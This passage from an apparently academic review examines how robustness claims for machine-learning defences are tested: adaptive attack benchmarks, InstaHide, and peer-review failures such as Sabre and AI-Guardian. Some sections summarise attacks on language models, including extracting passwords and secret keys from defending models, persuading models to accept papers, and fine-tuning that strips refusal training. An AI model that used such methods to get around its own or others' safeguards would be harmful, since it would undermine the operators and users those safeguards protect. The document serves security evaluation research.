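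More rounds also give an attacker more chances to get lucky, so Jain and colleagues tested whether the attacker learned from its failures. In three scenarios, they compared an attacker that could see its earlier attempts with one that could not, giving each 15 tries. The first won 13 of 36 contests and the second won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defending model approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is still large without them.

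They also saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials on the same model, but in only 11.8% on the other two. A static test built from attacks that worked on older models will probably lose effectiveness in a similar way, so a new model may pass because the attacks were made for a different one.

The results also show that a ranking may mean little. Opus did better than GPT-5.4 after 15 rounds but slightly worse after 3, 5 and 10, and none of these gaps is large enough to rule out chance. The order also depends on the scoring. The main rule mostly checks particular parts of the reply, while a broader rule counts forbidden text anywhere, even in a refusal that quotes it. Under the broader rule, the attacker beat Opus in 15.2% of contests and GPT-5.4 in 10.8%, which reverses their order.

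The differences between models were much clearer on single scenarios. Jain and colleagues repeated two scenarios with more contests. In one, attackers got the password from Opus in 30 of 60 contests and from Gemini in 3 of 60. In the other, attackers persuaded Gemini to accept the paper in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. A company choosing a model to handle passwords would learn more from the password results than from the overall ranking.

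Defenders can also tailor a defence to this benchmark. In an added paragraph, Jain and colleagues told the defending model to distrust later additions that contradict the original material, such as a certificate that clears a high-risk supplier. On six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. It fell from 13 wins in 45 to none in the conference scenario, but stayed at 18 in 45 in the password scenario. The paragraph closely fits some of the test scenarios, so the lower average may be weak evidence of protection against other tricks.

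The success rates do not estimate how often real attacks would work, because Jain and colleagues revised or dropped scenarios that were too easy or too hard. They aimed for a success rate of 30% to 70% when the same model played both sides. The attacker is also limited by the model behind it, which may refuse to write some attacks. Still, the main experiment took about 104 hours to run, so running time is a poor reason to test language model defences only against old prompts.

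### Minimum requirement or evidence of robustness

People in this debate disagree about what a reader may conclude when a defence passes a standard test, though few object to such tests. Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to be the minimum test for any new defence, and did not present it as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench went further, arguing on its website in 2020 that one could estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if the rules excluded the difficult designs. A later version of the site says "mostly without adaptive attacks", and the final paper thanks its reviewers for making this discussion more balanced.

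How much a pass is worth depends on how many bad defences the test catches. Suppose, as in the earlier payoff example, that one new defence in ten is sound and the other nine would fail against a thorough attack. Suppose also that sound defences always pass, and that the test catches a share *s* of the bad ones. The chance that a defence is sound if it passes is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9(1 − *s*))

This is 18% if the test catches half of the bad defences, 53% if it catches nine in ten and 92% if it catches 99 in 100. At 18%, a pass is only a reason to continue testing, but at 92% most readers would reasonably accept it as evidence. AutoAttack fully broke two of the four defences mentioned above, which would suggest that *s* is one half, but four cases are far too few to estimate it. The value is probably higher for the simpler designs that RobustBench accepts, and it will fall if authors keep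 adjusting their defences until they pass.

How thoroughly authors test a defence also depends on reviewers. Authors have more reason to be thorough if reviewers require the standard score and also ask what else they tried. But if reviewers accept the score alone, a team that has passed gains nothing by attacking its defence further, and the benchmark has made light testing more respectable.

Researchers could test how well leaderboard scores hold up under adaptive attack by drawing entries at random from different parts of a leaderboard, giving experienced attackers the same amount of time on each, and comparing the new scores with the old. If the ranking stayed roughly the same and the scores fell only slightly, a high place would be good evidence of robustness. The sample should include models from before AutoAttack existed, since nobody could have tuned those to it. If newer models lost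 much more accuracy than older ones with the same AutoAttack score, that would suggest researchers had tuned their models to AutoAttack.

The existing evidence is limited. For the three leading CIFAR-10 models in the RobustBench paper, the lowest known score was at most 0.06 points below the AutoAttack score. But those lower scores came from the models' own developers, who had added one more attack to AutoAttack, rather than from outsiders trying to break the models.

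Nasr and colleagues' comparison gave mixed results for language models. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's static attack ranked the four defences in the same order as the adaptive search, apart from a tie at 0%. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, so it could not rank the defences.

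## The view that the field rewards badly posed questions

Some critics argue that the field rewards claims that have little to do with security or are too vague to test. Researchers can publish a defence against attackers who do not exist, or promise privacy or safety without saying what would count as a failure. A shared benchmark can standardise how researchers test a claim, but the claim may still have either fault. If the critics are right, testing defences with better attacks would solve only part of the problem.

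### Small image changes and real attackers

Most defences for image classifiers are meant to stop attackers who make very small changes to an image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing example. Yet more than fifty papers used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only up to a fixed limit.

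Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given item, with changes nobody can notice | None found |
| A given item, with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems ordinary to people nearby | A disguise that fools a face recognition camera while guards watch |
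| Anything with a particular content or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Defence papers often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, but that attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over. Similarly, people who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped, so someone uploading it doesn't need to limit themselves to subtle changes to get past a copyright filter.

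Gilmer and colleagues tested how much protection a defence gives once the attacker ignores the usual limit on the size of changes. They chose a version of adversarial training that, despite many attempts, nobody had broken on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, typically within six tries, and required no knowledge of the model. The original claim was still correct because it covered only small changes, but it would be of little use to a company that wants to filter banned pictures.

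An attacker can also submit unaltered images until the classifier makes a mistake. Many defences increase the number of ordinary mistakes, which helps this attacker. Whether such a defence is worthwhile depends on *q*, the share of inputs that come from attackers who do follow the usual rules. The classifier's overall accuracy is

(1 − *q*) × ordinary accuracy + *q* × robust accuracy

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which one defence does better than an undefended classifier only if *q* is at least 7.1%. Newer defences lose less ordinary accuracy. By the CIFAR-10 scores in the previous section, RobustBench's leading model does better than a much smaller ordinary network once *q* exceeds about 1.5%. The loss of ordinary accuracy is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2018, at least on CIFAR-10, but the objection about attackers who ignore the limit is as strong as before.

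Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote both this paper and the 2014 panda paper, disagreed with his colleagues on part of the argument. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He also defended research on small changes as basic science. He and his 2014 co-authors had meant small changes to be a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped the solutions would carry over to other problems. By 2018 the best solutions had not carried over, and evaluation had proved hard.

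Unclear rules can also make a reasonable test look like a weak one. If the attacker has to act first, a defender can collect examples of the attack and train a detector on them. A static test is then fair, because the claim is only that the detector catches attacks already in use. If the attacker can study the detector first, the same test proves little. Many papers on detectors did not specify which situation they assumed. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that clearer rules might have prevented the cycle in which researchers proposed detectors and Carlini and Wagner broke them.

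### What attackers do in practice

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared research with practice in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against such attacks, from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. 63% used images in their tests, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five included an experiment on a real system.

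Apruzzese and colleagues then examined a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate a trusted website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. The researchers went through 4,600 of these to find 100 that someone might have designed to evade it. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used similar tricks for decades.

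Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot be certain how anyone made these pages. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". The sample also contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so it would have missed any page that a gradient attack had caused the detector to confidently label harmless. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but it does little to rule out the use of sophisticated ones.

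A classifier is also only one part of a deployed system. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated activity, fake accounts and unusual behaviour before a model classifies the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check was responsible. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want threat models to cover the whole system and include the costs of attack and defence. They also see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are common. This conflicts with a strict reading of Kerckhoffs's principle, but a company may reasonably pay for protection against the attackers it meets.

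Even the standard terms for an attacker's knowledge vary between papers. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper that calls an attacker who knows the model but not its training data "white-box", and another that calls the same attacker "gray-box". Two defences with the same claimed robustness may therefore have passed different tests.

Papers still disagree about whether gradient attacks matter in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that resource-intensive defences against them bring little benefit, because outsiders cannot see a network intrusion detector's gradients or freely query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) accepts that real attackers may not use gradients, but assumes that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. A gradient attack then approximates what they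 could achieve with many attempts. This is reasonable only if the system allows enough attempts, which Facebook's checks on automated activity are partly meant to prevent.

### InstaHide and an undefined promise

Research on small image changes at least has a precise question, but Carlini complains that InstaHide, the prize-winning privacy method from Princeton, never had one. For example, several hospitals could use InstaHide to train a model together without revealing their patients' scans. It blends each private image with another private image and several public ones in random proportions. It then flips the sign of randomly chosen pixel values, which it stores on a scale from −1 to 1.

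The method was attractive because the model lost little accuracy. *How to allow deep learning on your data without revealing your data* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) reported 90.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training and 72.0% for a method with differential privacy. According to Schultz, the team's Bell Labs award was worth $50,000, and the competition had 208 proposals.

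Carlini objected that the InstaHide paper called the method private without defining what an attacker should be unable to learn. Supporters could therefore answer any attack by saying they had meant some other kind of privacy. He praised the first author's experiments and code, and did not think the work was careless.

*InstaHide* (2020) does refer to a "conjectured security level" that rises with the size of the public dataset. In their slides, Huang and colleagues put the time needed to extract significant information at about *N*^(*k*−2), where *N* is the number of public images and *k* is the number of images in each blend. With a million public images and *k* = 6, that is 10^24 steps. But they did not define "significant", so it is unclear what would disprove the conjecture. The paper also includes a proof that some images would be hard to recover, but a patient could not tell from this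 whether a particular scan is safe.

Huang, Song and colleagues made a testable claim four months after the team first presented the method. *InstaHide Challenge* invited others to recover 100 private images, each encoded 50 times. Carlini says that he and his colleagues solved it the following week, and that their general attack needed less than $20 of rented computing.

Sanjeev Arora, the senior author, replied that InstaHide was never meant to be "a mission-critical encryption like RSA", a standard method for securing data. In later slides, Huang and colleagues gave a fuller defence:

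- The hospitals in their main example share only updates to the model, while the challenge gave attackers the encoded images and their labels. This is the most vulnerable way to use the method.
- The attack's running time grows with the cube of the number of private images, and would exceed 2,000 hours on a graphics processor for the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10.
- The attack cannot recover an image from a single encoding.
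- Classical cryptography has to hide everything about the input. InstaHide openly leaves some information visible, such as the fact that a picture shows a dog, in the hope of hiding most of the rest.

The point about how hospitals would use the method is a real limit on what the attack showed. The running time is less reassuring, because at the hourly price implied by Carlini's figures, 2,000 hours would cost roughly $3,300, or about 7 cents per image. Huang and colleagues also replaced their conjecture with one in which the computation needed for an attack grows at least with the cube of the number of private images, which is one million for the challenge. The new bound no longer depends on the number of public images. Carlini calls this kind of retreat moving the goalposts, and the change in the conjecture supports him.

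The attackers had to supply their own definitions of privacy. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues prove that if an encoding is good enough for learning two different tasks, it cannot be "strongly private", which roughly means that an attacker can't tell encodings of different data apart. The Princeton team had said openly that some information would remain visible, so this proof does not refute them. Reconstructing the private images is much more damaging, because it would count as a failure under almost any definition of privacy.

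The InstaHide team later told Carlini that they had informed the prize committee about the attack, and that the committee made the award knowing about it. The judges may have valued the idea despite the attack, or accepted that the attack did not apply to the intended use. But Carlini reports that the Bell Labs researcher who presented the award said he did not understand how InstaHide was secure, but that "it works nonetheless". He probably could not have checked this, because there was no agreed definition of privacy to test it against.

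### Language models and wider threat models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that vague questions have become normal in research on language models. They say the problems are now harder to define, solve and evaluate than those of image classifiers.

Even when an attack succeeds, it may not reveal an interesting weakness. For example, a chatbot might produce harmful text only because a user asked it to repeat that text. Researchers also struggle to build principled defences because they have no agreed limit on attacks and no reliable way to search for the worst one. In addition, tests usually rely on a model to judge whether answers are harmful. If a defence filters answers with a similar model, it removes the ones the judge would have counted as harmful, so it can get a nearly perfect score while letting through every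 harmful answer that both models miss.

Models meant to resist fine-tuning are an example of how a more ambitious claim can be harder to check. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. An attacker with a copy of the model can use fine-tuning to undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests. Some researchers try to build models that stay safe even then. This is harder to check because the attacker can change the model itself as well as the input.

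A tester of an ordinary image defence must search the possible changes to one input. When the attack uses fine-tuning, the tester must also search the possible changes to the model's parameters. Rando and colleagues say there are often 1,000 times as many parameters as values in an input. The tester must also choose the training data, the size of each training step and the length of training, and an unlucky choice can make the attack fail even though the model is vulnerable.

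Suppose there are 100 reasonable combinations of these settings and two of them break the defence. A team that tries ten at random has a 19% chance of including at least one of the two, and the other 81% of the time it would truthfully report that the defence survived ten attacks. For a fair test, the claim also needs a limit on the attacker's data and computing power, because an attacker with enough of both could teach the model the dangerous material from scratch. If a paper states no limit, its authors can dismiss a successful attack as needing too many resources, much as the InstaHide team did.

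### The reward for claiming too much

Carlini sees a preference among reviewers for defences that cover every threat model, which discourages authors from making narrower claims, even if those are easier to test. In his view, authors can reasonably limit the threat model, for example to attackers who cannot see the model's parameters, but they cannot also choose the attack by insisting that those attackers use a particular program.

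A broader claim is more likely to be false, and authors have less time to test each part of it. A team with eight weeks for testing can spend all eight on one threat model or two on each of four. If a defence has a 50% chance of surviving a thorough attack under each of the four, and the results are independent, it has a 6% chance of surviving them all. If reviewers accept only defences that appear to survive all four, they will reject most honest teams that test thoroughly, and many of the papers they accept will have passed only because their tests were weak. In practice the results would be related, so the chance would be higher than 6%, but the pressure on authors would be the same.

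Carlini goes further, saying that nearly any paper that claims strong results under every threat model is wrong. He would rather see modest progress done well. His account is based on his own experience up to 2020, and nobody seems to have compared acceptance rates for papers with narrow and broad claims. Reviewers also have a good reason to reject some narrow papers, since a team can choose a threat model because its defence works there.

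Reviewers have difficulty telling a realistic restriction from a convenient one. Gilmer and colleagues give an example of a realistic one from email research. Sculley and colleagues noticed that spammers were misspelling words filters looked for, and built a filter that could handle the misspellings. It still made errors against the worst possible attacker, but it dealt with an attack spammers were using at the time.

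### Toy problems or real ones

The critics disagree about the remedy. Gilmer and colleagues want security researchers to start from real systems and real attackers. Rando and colleagues want more precise sub-problems when the aim is scientific understanding, and give small image changes as an example of a useful sub-problem.

A precise question does not seem to produce strong tests by itself. Most of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 made precise claims about small changes to the input. But that precision made it easier to show that the claims were wrong, because Tramèr and colleagues could attack within the stated limit and report a lower accuracy. With InstaHide, by contrast, the two sides were still arguing about what the method had promised.

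Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that research has become harder because it finally deals with real security. Real attackers have no word limit, so a defence against attacks of a fixed length might protect nobody. They answer that researchers who can't solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving wider ones. This does not always follow. CaMeL, an agent design that fixes its actions before reading anything untrusted, limits what an attacker can achieve even if the language model itself is not robust. Rando and colleagues accept that extra safeguards have reduced harm, but worry that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems.

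Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack, so the field must be making progress. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement against the strongest ones. Which kind of attack matters depends on the threat model. Suppose a new model lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 10% to 0.1%, and that attempts are independent. If the model's provider bans users after 20 attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success falls from 88% to 2%. But an attacker who can make 5,000 attempts still has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A claim that a model is "harder to attack" therefore means little without the number of attempts the attacker gets.

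Rando and colleagues recommend that every paper say whether it studies a real vulnerability or a scientific question, and that reviewers judge it accordingly. An attack on a deployed chatbot can be worth publishing without an exact definition of harm if the danger is clear. A scientific paper should have a formal problem that others can measure, even if no real attacker works under its rules. Under this advice, a defence against tiny image changes could be good science without claiming to protect self-driving cars. InstaHide would have had to say what protection a hospital could rely on.

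The advice would work only if reviewers enforced it. Otherwise, authors could call their work scientific when asked about real attackers and practical when asked for a definition. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar request in 2018, asking authors either to adopt a realistic threat model or to give a reason other than security for studying small changes.

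## Whether peer review can catch weak testing

Reviewers see a defence before a conference publishes it, so they could reject it for weak testing or ask for a stronger test. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a top computer security conference, accepted one defence in 2023 and another in 2024 even though graphs in their papers showed that something had gone wrong in the tests. Some researchers want conferences to review defences more competently, but others doubt that unpaid reviewers can do this in a few weeks.

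### A score that no classifier can reach

The 2024 paper proposed a defence called Sabre. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, pointed to a graph of Sabre's accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and researchers usually let the attacker change each one by up to 0.3. The graph continued to 0.5, where Sabre was still over 60% accurate.

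As with the error-correcting codes defence, this limit lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey square. A black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.5, a white pixel can fall from 1 to 0.5, and every other pixel has less far to go. Write *p*ₖ for the chance that it answers "*k*" when it receives the grey square. If each digit makes up a tenth of the test images, its accuracy is

(1/10)*p*₀ + (1/10)*p*₁ + … + (1/10)*p*₉ = 1/10

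because the ten chances add up to 1. The result is the same whether the classifier always gives one answer or guesses at random. This simple attack therefore limits any classifier to 10%, and a better attack could only lower the figure. (The digits in MNIST are slightly unbalanced, so a classifier that always gave the most common one would score about 11%.) Carlini says that he and his co-authors had already published this argument twice.

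In another of the paper's tests, Sabre labelled 83% of inputs correctly without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can leave an input unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. Sabre's developers replied that the defence removes noise from its inputs, which improves accuracy. That might explain the 94%, but the test was still too weak because, as Carlini points out, an attack that did nothing would have been stronger than the ones they used.

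A reviewer could have noticed both problems without running any code, and the second one requires only a comparison of two numbers.

### Three one-line corrections

Carlini then found the cause in the code. Attackers use a substitute slope for steps such as rounding, which have no usable slope of their own. Sabre's test used one on a step that already had a usable slope, and this weakened the attack. When Carlini changed one line to remove the substitute, robust accuracy fell to 0% (*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, 2024).

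The developers answered that their released code was incomplete, and sent a new version with a component that the paper had never mentioned. They said they had left the component out of the paper because conference papers are short and it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini accepts that released code may have bugs, but argues that this explanation contradicts itself. If the component is needed to stop his attack, the paper should have described it, and if it isn't needed, the defence is broken. His argument is convincing, because authors can reasonably omit routine details to save space, but not a part without which accuracy falls to zero.

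The new version also failed. This time the test lacked a substitute slope for a rounding step that did need one, and Carlini broke the defence by adding it, again in one line. The developers said the defence needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini says that he emailed them six times in six weeks without getting a description or code, and that an appeal to the conference's program chairs brought no new information. He published his criticism on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. Later that month the developers sent a version with about 300 changed lines, and he broke it by disabling one line.

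By then, the defence being discussed differed from the one the reviewers had approved. Better reviewers could have rejected the original paper because of its graphs, but they could not have judged components it didn't describe.

### The 2023 paper

In AI-Guardian, the defence from the previous year's conference, the server overwrites some of an image's pixels with a secret pattern before labelling it. The model has been trained to give such images scrambled labels, which the server then unscrambles. An attacker may know the model and query the defended system, but the defence depends on the attacker not knowing which pixels change, what the pattern is or how the labels are scrambled.

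In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) worked out all three of AI-Guardian's secrets. Each stage of his attack succeeded on all 100 models he tested, which had different secrets. The developers had claimed 98% robustness, but when he attacked their own models, changing each pixel by at most 0.25, no image kept its correct label, and 92% of the time the model gave the wrong label he had chosen. The developers gave him their code and acknowledged that the attack worked.

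Carlini said he chose AI-Guardian because a top conference had accepted it and because it was "obviously insecure". He based the second judgement on the paper's own results and omissions:

| In the AI-Guardian paper | Why it is a warning sign |
|---|---|
| Attacks succeed at most 30% of the time when each pixel may change by 2.0 | Pixels only run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1.0 already allows any image to replace any other |
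| Replacing the central 90% of an image works less than 15% of the time | Almost all of the digit is in that area |
| One attack succeeds 20% of the time with a limit of 0.75 and under 10% with a limit of 1.0 | Every change allowed at 0.75 is also allowed at 1.0 |
| No attempt to discover the secret by querying the system | The whole defence depends on the secret |

Suppose a classifier labels 98% of ordinary digits correctly. If an attacker replaces each image with a picture of a different digit, the classifier will name the new digit about 98% of the time, and the test will count each of those answers as an error. An attack success rate of 30% is therefore far too low. The result for the central 90% is weaker evidence. Carlini called it impossible in 2024, but his 2023 description, "exceptionally unlikely", was more accurate, because a classifier could in theory have learned to read only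 the edges of the image.

The two cases show that reviewers at a leading conference can miss glaring errors, but not how often they do, because Carlini picked AI-Guardian for its obvious flaws. Reviewers also reject many bad papers. Carlini wrote in 2020 that many defences posted as preprints have obvious flaws and never get accepted.

### Too few experts, or too little use of them

In the same 2020 post, Carlini estimated that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had each received between 50 and 100 defences in their most recent rounds. With so many submissions, some will probably go to reviewers who have never attacked a defence. Even if each defence had a 95% chance of getting an expert reviewer, the chance that at least one had none would be 92% with 50 submissions (1 − 0.95^50) and over 99% with 100. On average, between 2.5 and 5 defences would have no expert reviewer, though some of these would be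 rejected for other reasons.

Total submissions have grown since then. Schaeffer and colleagues say that NeurIPS received over 27,000 in 2025, about ten times the number it received less than a decade earlier, and that the number of qualified reviewers has grown much more slowly. They took the figure from a news site in June 2025, when reviewing had barely begun, so the conference's final count may differ. The figure also covers all of machine learning, so it does not show how many submissions were defences.

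Reviewers are either volunteers or authors who must review in return for submitting a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues know of only two incentives to review well: the best reviewers get free registration, and conferences can reject the papers of authors who write poor reviews, though they rarely do. Reviewers have several weeks, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer. They therefore think it is impractical to prevent flawed papers through better reviewing, and want conferences to publish refutations instead.

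In 2024, Carlini explained the shortage differently. He thought that hundreds or even thousands of people were by then able to break defences like Sabre. If so, the problem for conferences is finding these people and persuading them to review. He also suggested that general reviewers don't recognise when they need help. If a submission claimed to settle P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science, even a reviewer who knew little theory would ask for an expert. He argued that a claim to have solved adversarial examples should prompt the same request, but often doesn't.

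Schaeffer and colleagues' point about time is stronger for some flaws than for others. In the 2020 re-evaluation of thirteen defences, experienced attackers spent up to about three person-weeks on each. At that rate, attacking 50 to 100 submissions would take experts 150 to 300 person-weeks, which no conference could expect from volunteers. Attacking only the quarter about to be accepted would take about 40 to 75. But Carlini wrote in the AI-Guardian paper that breaking a published defence typically takes a few hours. If he is right about most defences, a handful of specialists could test all the likely acceptances. Lack of time is a poor excuse for missing an impossible score in a graph, because checking for one takes minutes.

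A paper can be unsound even after the extra attention that comes with a prize. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, an Outstanding Paper at ICML 2022 claimed that training on a condensed version of a dataset protects privacy. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr responded that the method was no more private than a naive alternative and did worse than a standard one. They also found that the proof assumed something stronger than what it concluded. An expert could have found the fault in the proof by reading it, but the privacy comparison required new tests.

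### Checklists on the review form

Conferences could help reviewers who aren't experts by telling them what to look for. Carlini had tried to do this with a guide published in 2019. It included the checks that AI-Guardian failed, but reviewers still accepted the paper four years later. Publishing a guide is not enough, because reviewers may not have read it.

A compulsory form might work better. Authors would have to report accuracy without an attack, accuracy as the attack is allowed larger changes, until it falls to the level of guessing, and the results of white-box and black-box attacks on the same images. A program could then flag implausibly high scores. It would have flagged Sabre, AI-Guardian and at least two of the thirteen defences from 2020, because the papers on error-correcting codes and temporal dependency also reported attacks that failed even with very large changes.

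The form has to require these results, because both IEEE S&P papers revealed their weak testing through results they could have left out. If Sabre's developers had ended their MNIST graph at 0.3, it would not have shown reviewers an impossible score. A form that only asked whether the reported results look plausible would reward authors for reporting less.

Authors would also learn to satisfy the form, and an attack with the wrong objective can still pass checks like these. In the payoff model described earlier, reviewers would have to reject more than 91% of lightly tested papers before the risk of rejection alone made thorough testing worthwhile for authors. A form could catch the worst cases with little effort, but it is unlikely to catch that many.

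### What surveys of published papers have counted

Several teams have looked for flaws in papers that had already passed review. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers that leading security conferences had published over the previous decade. They looked for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists the ten, which include unrepresentative data, comparisons with unsuitable baselines, testing only in the laboratory and an inappropriate threat model. An inappropriate threat model is the closest of these to testing with a weak attack, but a paper can have a sensible threat model and still test its defence badly.

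In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) similarly surveyed research on language models. They searched eight leading security and software engineering conferences from 2023 and 2024 and kept all 72 papers in which a language model was essential to the method. About half of these studied the security or safety of the models themselves, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding bugs. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed their differences. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the original authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found.

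The finding that every paper had a flaw is less serious than it sounds, because the survey checked for nine pitfalls. If each affected 20% of papers independently, 87% of papers would have at least one (1 − 0.8^9). Some pitfalls are also hard to avoid. A researcher who uses a commercial model usually can't find out whether the test questions were in its training data. The reviewers marked 47 papers for this problem, but in 27 of them they judged it only likely. None of the nine pitfalls is the use of a weak or non-adaptive attack, so the survey does not show how many defences had poor tests.

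The survey by Evertz and colleagues does show that reviewers often accept robustness results that nobody can check. Of the 72 papers, 53 did not identify the exact version of the model, and none of them acknowledged this as a problem. To test how much the version matters, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key and tried to extract it with 16 kinds of attack, making 1,000 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on a later one. On one copy of CodeLlama, they succeeded 14.3% of the time when the model's parameters were stored with 8 bits each and 69.5% with 2 bits. A paper that names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could therefore report an attack success rate less than a third of another paper's, even if its defence does nothing. Reviewers could easily require papers to state the exact version.

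### Required code and artefact evaluation

Reviewers could also insist on seeing the code. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 744 papers that used machine learning, published between 2013 and 2022 at the four leading security conferences. Only 298 came with code. The team allowed an hour to get each program working and up to ten hours to train a model, and counted a result as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published figure. Of the 298 programs, 56% did not run at all and 20% reproduced the claimed results, which amounts to 59 papers, or 8% of the original 744. Many of the other results may be correct, since a program can fail because of a missing file or an outdated software package.

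Some conferences have set up artefact evaluation committees, whose members try to run the code and use the data from accepted papers. Authors take part voluntarily. A paper can earn one badge if its materials are available, another if the code works and a third if the committee reproduces the main results.

If one of these committees had run Sabre's code correctly, it would probably have got the same inflated score and awarded a badge, because an error in the code made the attack weak. Olszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their own study would also reproduce mistakes in the code. Having the code did help Carlini find the faulty line. Required code is therefore most useful to someone who wants to attack the defence, which a reviewer with only an afternoon is unlikely to attempt.

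It is also uncertain whether the committees have made more results reproducible. Olszewski and colleagues compared the share of papers with code before 2020, when the USENIX Security conference introduced its committee, with the share from 2020 onwards. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.068), and they concluded that the committees had not yet achieved their goals. That conclusion is too strong. The comparison included three other conferences that had no committee during those years, which diluted any effect at USENIX. The test was also weak. If the team shuffled the ten yearly figures, as their description suggests, there are only 120 ways to divide them into seven earlier and three later years, so *p* could not have fallen below about 0.008, which is above the 0.005 threshold they recommend.

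*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a better comparison, using 2,009 papers from 2013 to 2023 at four smaller security conferences. ACSAC and WiSec introduced artefact committees in 2017, while AsiaCCS and Euro S&P had none. Only 3.9% of the papers came with code that reproduced their results. At ACSAC, over 90% of the available artefacts went through the committee, and those that did were more likely to run. WiSec did about as well as the two conferences without committees. Selection may explain part of ACSAC's advantage, since authors whose code works have more reason to submit it.

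Even a good artefact committee has no influence on which papers a conference accepts, because it usually evaluates papers after acceptance and, as Olszewski and colleagues note, does not communicate with the reviewers. A badge also doesn't guarantee that code is easy to reuse. *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* examined how easily other researchers could build on 97 artefacts with the highest badge. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute reported in *Even verified cybersecurity research artifacts can be hard to reuse* (2026) that the study found "significant room for improvement". This matters for defences because a re-evaluation has to adapt the original code, and a program that can only repeat the original test is little help to a researcher trying to break the defence.

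### How to find out whether better reviewing works

Conferences could measure how well their reviewers detect weak tests by planting flaws in defence papers. With the authors' permission, organisers would insert an impossible score into some papers and replace a strong attack with a weak one in others, then send them out for review. Half of the reviewers would get the compulsory form. If 30% of reviewers noticed the flaw without the form and 60% with it, a trial with about 42 reviews in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the form helped only with impossible scores, conferences would still need specialists to catch weak attacks.

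Reviewers would probably read more carefully than usual if they knew about the trial, but might resent spending hours on a fake paper if they hadn't been told. A conference could reduce both problems by announcing that a few of the coming year's submissions will contain planted flaws, without saying which. NeurIPS ran experiments on the consistency of its reviewing in 2014 and 2021, so large conferences are willing to study their own decisions.

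A conference could test whether specialist reviewers help by assigning an experienced attacker to review a random half of its defence submissions. Independent attackers would later spend the same amount of time on every accepted defence, without knowing which group it came from. If specialist reviewers help, the gap between the published robust accuracy and the accuracy under the new attacks should be smaller for the papers they reviewed. Researchers could use the same measurement to evaluate a rule change by comparing conferences that adopted the rule with similar ones that didn't. The studies of artefact committees counted working code, which is easier to measure, but more papers can come with working code without testing their defences against better attacks.

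An easier study could use the reviews that ICLR publishes, including those of rejected papers. Researchers could draw accepted and rejected defences at random from the same year and attack them all. If the rejected papers had exaggerated their robustness much more than the accepted ones, reviewers would already be filtering out some weak tests. The reviews would also show whether anyone had asked for a stronger attack and what the authors did in response.

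## Whether preprints and attack papers correct the record

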